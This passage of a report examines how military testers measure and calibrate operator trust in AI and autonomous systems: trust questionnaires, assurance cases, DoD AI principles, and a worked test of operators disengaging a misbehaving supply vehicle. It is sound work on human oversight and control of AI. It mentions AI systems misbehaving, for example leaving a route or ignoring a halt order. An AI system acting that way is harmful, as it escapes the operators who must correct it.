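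An Australian experiment gives TOAST better support. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023), students viewed 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope and identified each one's type and heading. An aid called SAM gave spoken advice that was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and never right in fog, which made it right half the time overall. One group heard the advice in a monotone, another heard the pitch rise and fall at random, and a third heard the pitch rise on whichever part of the advice was wrong. The students learned after each ship whether their answer was correct, and they completed TOAST at the end. The researchers hid two attention checks among its items, such as an instruction to select "Generally Agree", and excluded three students who missed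 both. They excluded two more for slow completion and analysed the remaining 93.

Carter and colleagues measured how well the students used the advice, with a statistic that rises when people accept more correct advice and less incorrect advice. It reflects calibrated trust more closely than a count of acceptances. TOAST scores correlated with it at 0.36 overall. Part of that correlation comes from differences between the groups, because students who heard the informative voice scored higher on both measures. Within the groups, the correlation was 0.57 with the informative voice, 0.22 with the monotone and zero with the random pitch.

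Each group had only about 31 people, so these figures are rough. The paper prints exactly the same result for the TOAST correlation and a second correlation in the informative-voice group, which suggests a copying error. The paper's wording about the strength of the evidence fits the TOAST result, so that figure is probably correct. If the pattern holds, a high TOAST score is a sign of good use mainly when operators can tell which outputs to doubt.

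Students who heard the informative voice gave SAM an average TOAST score of 5.39, although half its advice was wrong. Helper, which was 90 per cent accurate, scored 5.27. The students' rating of SAM was reasonable, since an aid that flags its own errors can be very useful. But in its briefing on the 2022 experiment, IDA said it wanted a standard scale for comparing systems, and these scores would rank SAM above the more accurate Helper. Comparisons are safer when the same kind of operators do the same task with each system.

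Evidence from military aviation also counts against relying on trust scores alone. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, reported in 2026 that trust questionnaires were not enough to predict aviators' use of automation. Circumstances mattered more, as aviators were more likely to delegate changing tasks such as tracking and complied with the automation more when their workload was high.

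### Older and newer alternatives

The Jian scale has had more public scrutiny than TOAST, with mixed results. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) criticises the scale's development because the original researchers tested single words, turned them into statements without reporting how, and may never have tested the statements. The researchers also treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. When Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, the answers formed two factors, trust and distrust, instead of one. TOAST's two factors are different, and a low TOAST score does not show whether an operator has no confidence in a system or actively suspects it.

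*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports more favorable evidence for the Jian scale. In the first of two studies, 270 people read a description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Ratings of the good and bad versions differed by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations. That is far more than the difference in TOAST scores between the two Helpers, but the comparison favors the Jian scale because a written description can make a system's failings much more obvious than a few minutes of use.

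The second study, with another 270 people, varied the system's integrity, meaning whether it operated fairly and in line with its user's goals. It again found large differences in TOAST scores. This is a drawback of IDA's decision to leave intent out. Razin and Alexander count the expectation that a system serves its user's intended goal as one basis of trust, but TOAST touches on it only in the item about achieving one's goals.

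In both studies, models that included trust scores accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in people's intentions to use the system. Participants had only read about the system and reported their intentions in a questionnaire, so these studies, like those of TOAST, do not show whether trust scores predict behaviour. The same research produced a three-item version of the Jian scale that predicted intentions similarly. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) used those items to measure whether people could trust the tool, were confident in it and found it reliable. Three items are far easier to repeat during a mission than nine, but they would not distinguish operator A from operator B.

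The US Army has instead started on a survey for weapons alone, which its Armaments Center took on for a defence department centre on calibrated trust. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues at the Armaments Center judge TOAST and similar scales too general to capture trust in a weapon during battle. They add that the data behind those scales came mainly from civilians or from young military personnel with little operational experience. Their own data came from 114 soldiers at six events, which ranged from a table-top wargame to live firing with armed drones and a four-legged robot.

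With advice from experienced soldiers at West Point, they wrote questions about staying concealed, avoiding friendly fire, covering a flank and carrying out orders to kill. Some questions asked soldiers to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy". This choice makes sense to infantry, but IDA had tried to avoid comparing machines with people.

The first results came from a factor analysis of answers from 67 soldiers at three of the events, which produced four factors. One concerned following the mission plan and functioning properly, another negligence or danger, and a third how the device compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because positive statements about trust counted negatively towards it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The sample was also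 small for finding four factors.

In *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, Lee (2025) similarly tries to write questions for a particular machine and task. The instrument measures what Lee calls responsivity. In pilot data, its scores were higher for the system designed to have more responsivity, but some respondents appeared to have copied and pasted their answers.

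Neither alternative yet has better evidence than TOAST for use with weapons. A tester could use TOAST to measure its two tested factors and add a few questions about the weapon, scored separately. The Army team planned to use established questionnaires alongside its own items. If it gave both to the same soldiers, it could check which better predicts what they do with the weapon.

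## Using trust evidence to decide whether a system may be fielded

The score from any trust questionnaire describes the operators. An official deciding whether to field a system also needs to know whether the system deserves the operators' trust, and how good the evidence for that is. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) explains how testers can argue from their results to that decision.

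### Tate's three conditions

A system is trustworthy, in Tate's definition, to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. Its intended users dependably employ it correctly.

The third condition concerns the human and the machine as a pair. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to take sudden action after hours of boredom. People are very bad at monitoring a task they otherwise take no part in, so the pair will fail even if the software works as designed and the driver is competent. The car is untrustworthy under this definition, even if the driver is blamed for the failure.

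His second example is software that marks possible cancers on medical images. It helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. One explanation is the laboratory effect, in which people behave differently because they know they are in an experiment. Operators also know when they are in an operational test, so a good result on the third condition may partly reflect their extra concentration.

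Operator trust matters because of this third condition. An operator who switches off a good system, or relies on it for the wrong tasks, is not using it correctly. Designers also build much of the division of work between human and machine into the hardware and software, so better training or a new display after fielding can't always correct a poor division.

### Why designers cannot build trust in

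Tate disagrees with the idea, common among executives and researchers, that developers should "build in" trust. He argues that a watchmaker can build accuracy into a watch alone, whereas trust depends on other people, who want different things from the system. He knows of no design method that reliably produces the right trust in all of them. Developers have to work with users, often by trial and error, to find out which way of operating the system and which information about it lead to appropriate trust.

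That is a good argument against relying on design alone, but design can still help a lot. In the submarine experiment, students made better use of an aid whose voice was designed to rise on the doubtful part of its advice.

### Assurance cases and their audiences

Tate calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified settings. An assurance case is the set of explicit arguments, backed by evidence, that gives them this confidence. Safety and cybersecurity engineers use such cases routinely. Anyone making one has to establish who needs to be confident, how much confidence the risks and benefits call for, and how much the evidence justifies.

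Different audiences need different arguments. A regulator wants proof that a self-driving car meets the law, while the manufacturer wants to know that it can bear the liability. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the first flight carried the airline's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate points out that this was irrelevant to regulators but might well have influenced passengers.

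A commander needs assurance before deploying a system. An operator needs to rely on it appropriately, which depends on the interface, training and practice as well as on test results. Operators' trust scores can provide part of the commander's assurance, but they do little to help an operator learn when to doubt the system, because they only show that colleagues trust it.

The method also makes vague requirements testable. A programme states which audience needs which evidence, for which claim and at what level of confidence, instead of asking for a "transparent" system. Testers can then work back from the claim to the data they must collect. Each decision has its own case, since a safety release for a test range requires less evidence than permission to field the system.

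Tate is optimistic that existing tools and standards are adequate, but he offers no worked example and no evidence that programmes with assurance cases fielded better systems. An assurance case can lay out its argument explicitly and still contain a false premise. For example, the Army's mistaken assumption in 1991 about how long Patriot crews would run their batteries could have gone into one unchecked.

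### The limits of transparency

Razin and Alexander call it a widespread myth that people will trust AI more if it is more transparent. If a system performs badly, transparency should lower trust in it, and that is calibration working properly. The more worrying research they cite found that transparency can make calibration worse:

- Explanations sometimes undermined trust in systems that deserved it.
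- Explanations that oversimplified the system's reasoning pushed trust too high in some cases and too low in others.
- Users tended not to examine each explanation. They formed a general impression of the AI and trusted it or not on that basis.
- Unless users were highly motivated, signs of transparency could reassure them even when the transparency was a pretence.

Razin and Alexander describe each finding in about a sentence and report no effect sizes, so their review shows that these things can happen but not how often. A tester can measure how often they happen with a particular system by running trials with and without the explanation and comparing how many errors operators catch.

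The information people need about a system depends on their role. According to Razin and Alexander, operators need to understand what a system is for and when to expect it to work, but need less detail on how it works internally. A developmental tester may need access to the code.

### Why one test is not enough

Conventional equipment changes slowly after testing, mostly by wearing out, whereas AI can get better as it learns or worse as conditions differ more from its training data. Razin and Alexander warn that a change seen in one setting may not carry over to another. Tactics also change quickly in a war, and units start using systems in ways nobody tested.

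Operators also change, and they can keep trusting a system after it has proved unreliable. In one experiment that Razin and Alexander cite, people followed robots out of a building in a simulated emergency even after seeing the robots make mistakes that would have caused serious injury or death. A failure in one function can also lower trust in unrelated functions. A trust score measured before a software update or a serious failure may be a poor guide to trust afterwards.

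Even repeated tests leave most conditions untried. In a 2019 IDA briefing on testing autonomy, Wojton and colleagues told the director of DOT&E that preparing for autonomous systems would mean changing the whole acquisition process, from the first concept onwards. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) followed with *Trustworthy Autonomy*, the first half of a roadmap for testers, which covers how to assess effectiveness. They thought the Defense Department's earlier studies had only partly dealt with how to certify safety and performance.

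Another 2020 briefing by Porter and Wojton, summarised in the Test Science Research Document Library, explains why it is hard to vouch for a system in untested conditions. Testers must infer how it will decide, and the inference is valid only if they know what causes its decisions. Suppose a vehicle stops for a person in all of 200 trials. If it recognises the human form, it will probably stop for a soldier in a new setting, but it may not if it was reacting to the orange vests that the range staff wore. Testers cannot tell from the 200 successes alone which explanation is correct.

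Razin and Alexander accept that people can never fully know what an AI system may do. An assurance case can partly make up for this by restricting where the system operates, and the operator's ability to stop the system adds further protection.

### The department's five AI principles

The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI on 21 February 2020 and reaffirmed them in a May 2021 memorandum. The table summarises them using that memorandum and the glossary of *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

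| Principle | Requirement | What trust research can contribute | Who draws the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Evidence on whether operators still exercise judgement or just accept outputs | Inference |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Little so far, as the effect of fairness on operators' calibration is unclear | Razin and Alexander |
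| Traceable | Relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how to operate it | Tests of what operators understand | Inference |
| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses, and is safe, secure and effective in them throughout its life | Evidence on whether operators keep to those uses | Inference |
| Governable | The AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves | Trials of whether operators notice misbehaviour and stop it | Inference; Razin and Alexander propose assurance cases for this principle |

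The manual gives some support to the inferences on traceability and governability. It requires testers to evaluate all five principles. Separately, it requires them to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. It does not link these measures to specific principles.

To assess traceability, a tester could describe 20 situations to operators, ask whether the system would handle each one, and compare their answers with the results. If the system handles 12, an operator who always answers yes will score 60 per cent while knowing nothing about its limits. The tester should therefore report operators' answers for the eight failures separately. Even perfect answers would cover only part of the traceability principle, which also calls for auditable methods, data sources and design documents.

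Governability depends partly on the machine. The Department of Defense manual mentions automatic alerts, automatic disengagement and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. A person who has to act needs a working control and enough information to know when to use it. The Patriot crews of 2003 may have lacked that information.

A high questionnaire score proves neither principle. TOAST measures only what operators believe about their understanding of the system and its performance, and an operator with a very high opinion of the system may watch it less closely and take longer to notice a fault. The manual could be misread on this point because it also includes an instruction to evaluate "the existence of confidence" between user and system, and misplaced confidence would meet that wording.

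### A worked governability claim

In a hypothetical example, the Army wants to field an uncrewed supply vehicle. Its assurance case includes the claim that operators will disengage a misbehaving vehicle within 20 seconds. The testers first define misbehaviour, such as leaving the route or ignoring an order to halt. They start the clock when the misbehaviour begins, so that the measured time includes noticing it, which is the step most likely to go wrong. At 10 metres per second the vehicle covers 200 metres in 20 seconds, so the case must also justify the 20-second limit for the places where the vehicle will drive.

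The testers introduce faults without warning, while operators are doing their usual work and after long uneventful stretches. An operator who has seen one fault will look out for the next, so each of the 30 operators gets only one. The testers also count needless stops, because an operator who halted the vehicle every 15 seconds would always meet the limit but never deliver any supplies.

If all 30 operators succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The chance of 30 successes in 30 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰, where *p* is the true failure rate, and this chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.095. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 5 per cent, the testers would need 59 trials without a failure, and to bring it below 1 per cent they would need 299. A single failure in the original 30 trials would raise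 the limit to about 15 per cent.

Using fewer people would weaken the result. If ten operators did three trials each, and each operator's results had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the 30 trials would provide about as much information as 15 independent ones, and the limit would be about 18 per cent.

Whether 9.5 per cent is acceptable depends on how often the vehicle misbehaves, which needs separate evidence. If it misbehaves once in 1,000 hours and the fleet drives 100,000 hours a year, operators would face about 100 faults a year and could fail to stop nine or ten of them in time. A commander might accept that on an empty desert road but not in a town. The 9.5 per cent figure applies only to faults like those in the trials.

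When operators fail, trust scores can help explain why. If operators who responded slowly rated the vehicle's performance very highly, they may have assumed it was working properly, and training that includes its failures could help. If they distrusted it but were busy with the radio, they need fewer other duties.

### Policy in late 2026

The 2020 principles appear to remain in force. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) describes "Responsible AI" as the department's approach to implementing them. GAO also found problems with collaboration and staffing in the office that oversees this approach. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials acknowledge AI projects don't always follow the department's guidelines closely.

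The operational testing manual is also still current. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the renamed Department of War's list, showed it unchanged in July 2026, with DOT&E as the responsible office. IDA lost its DOT&E contract support in the 2025 cuts but still names the office as its Operational Evaluation Division's main sponsor, which suggests the relationship has continued in some form.

Guidance for earlier, developmental tests is closer to IDA's view of trust. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) names calibrated trust, human-systems integration and human-machine teaming as areas to test early, to avoid costly rework. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026) recommends assurance case arguments, as Tate did. It also says that the department's measures of human-autonomy teaming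 are not yet comprehensive or mature.

The department's leaders now put more weight on speed. In January the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A new board can waive requirements that are not set by law. The strategy does not mention or rescind the five principles, but it orders a review to bring all existing AI guidance into line with its directives.

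It also makes usage and mission impact the main basis for deciding which AI projects to fund. Usage, like a raw acceptance rate, doesn't show whether operators were right to rely on the system. Mission impact is a better guide if officials measure it separately.

The biggest gap is generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and many software agents. The operational testing manual excludes it until test procedures mature, and the 2025 guidebook leaves its emerging issues to later editions. Meanwhile, the Department of War wants agents to support battle management and wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. Each new model may behave differently from the one operators have learned to trust. If a unit received an update every month and repeated the 59 disengagement trials each time, it would run 708 trials a year. The manual requires programme managers to set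 criteria in advance for when a fielded system must be retested, and for systems that change this often, those criteria will largely determine how much anyone knows about operators' trust.
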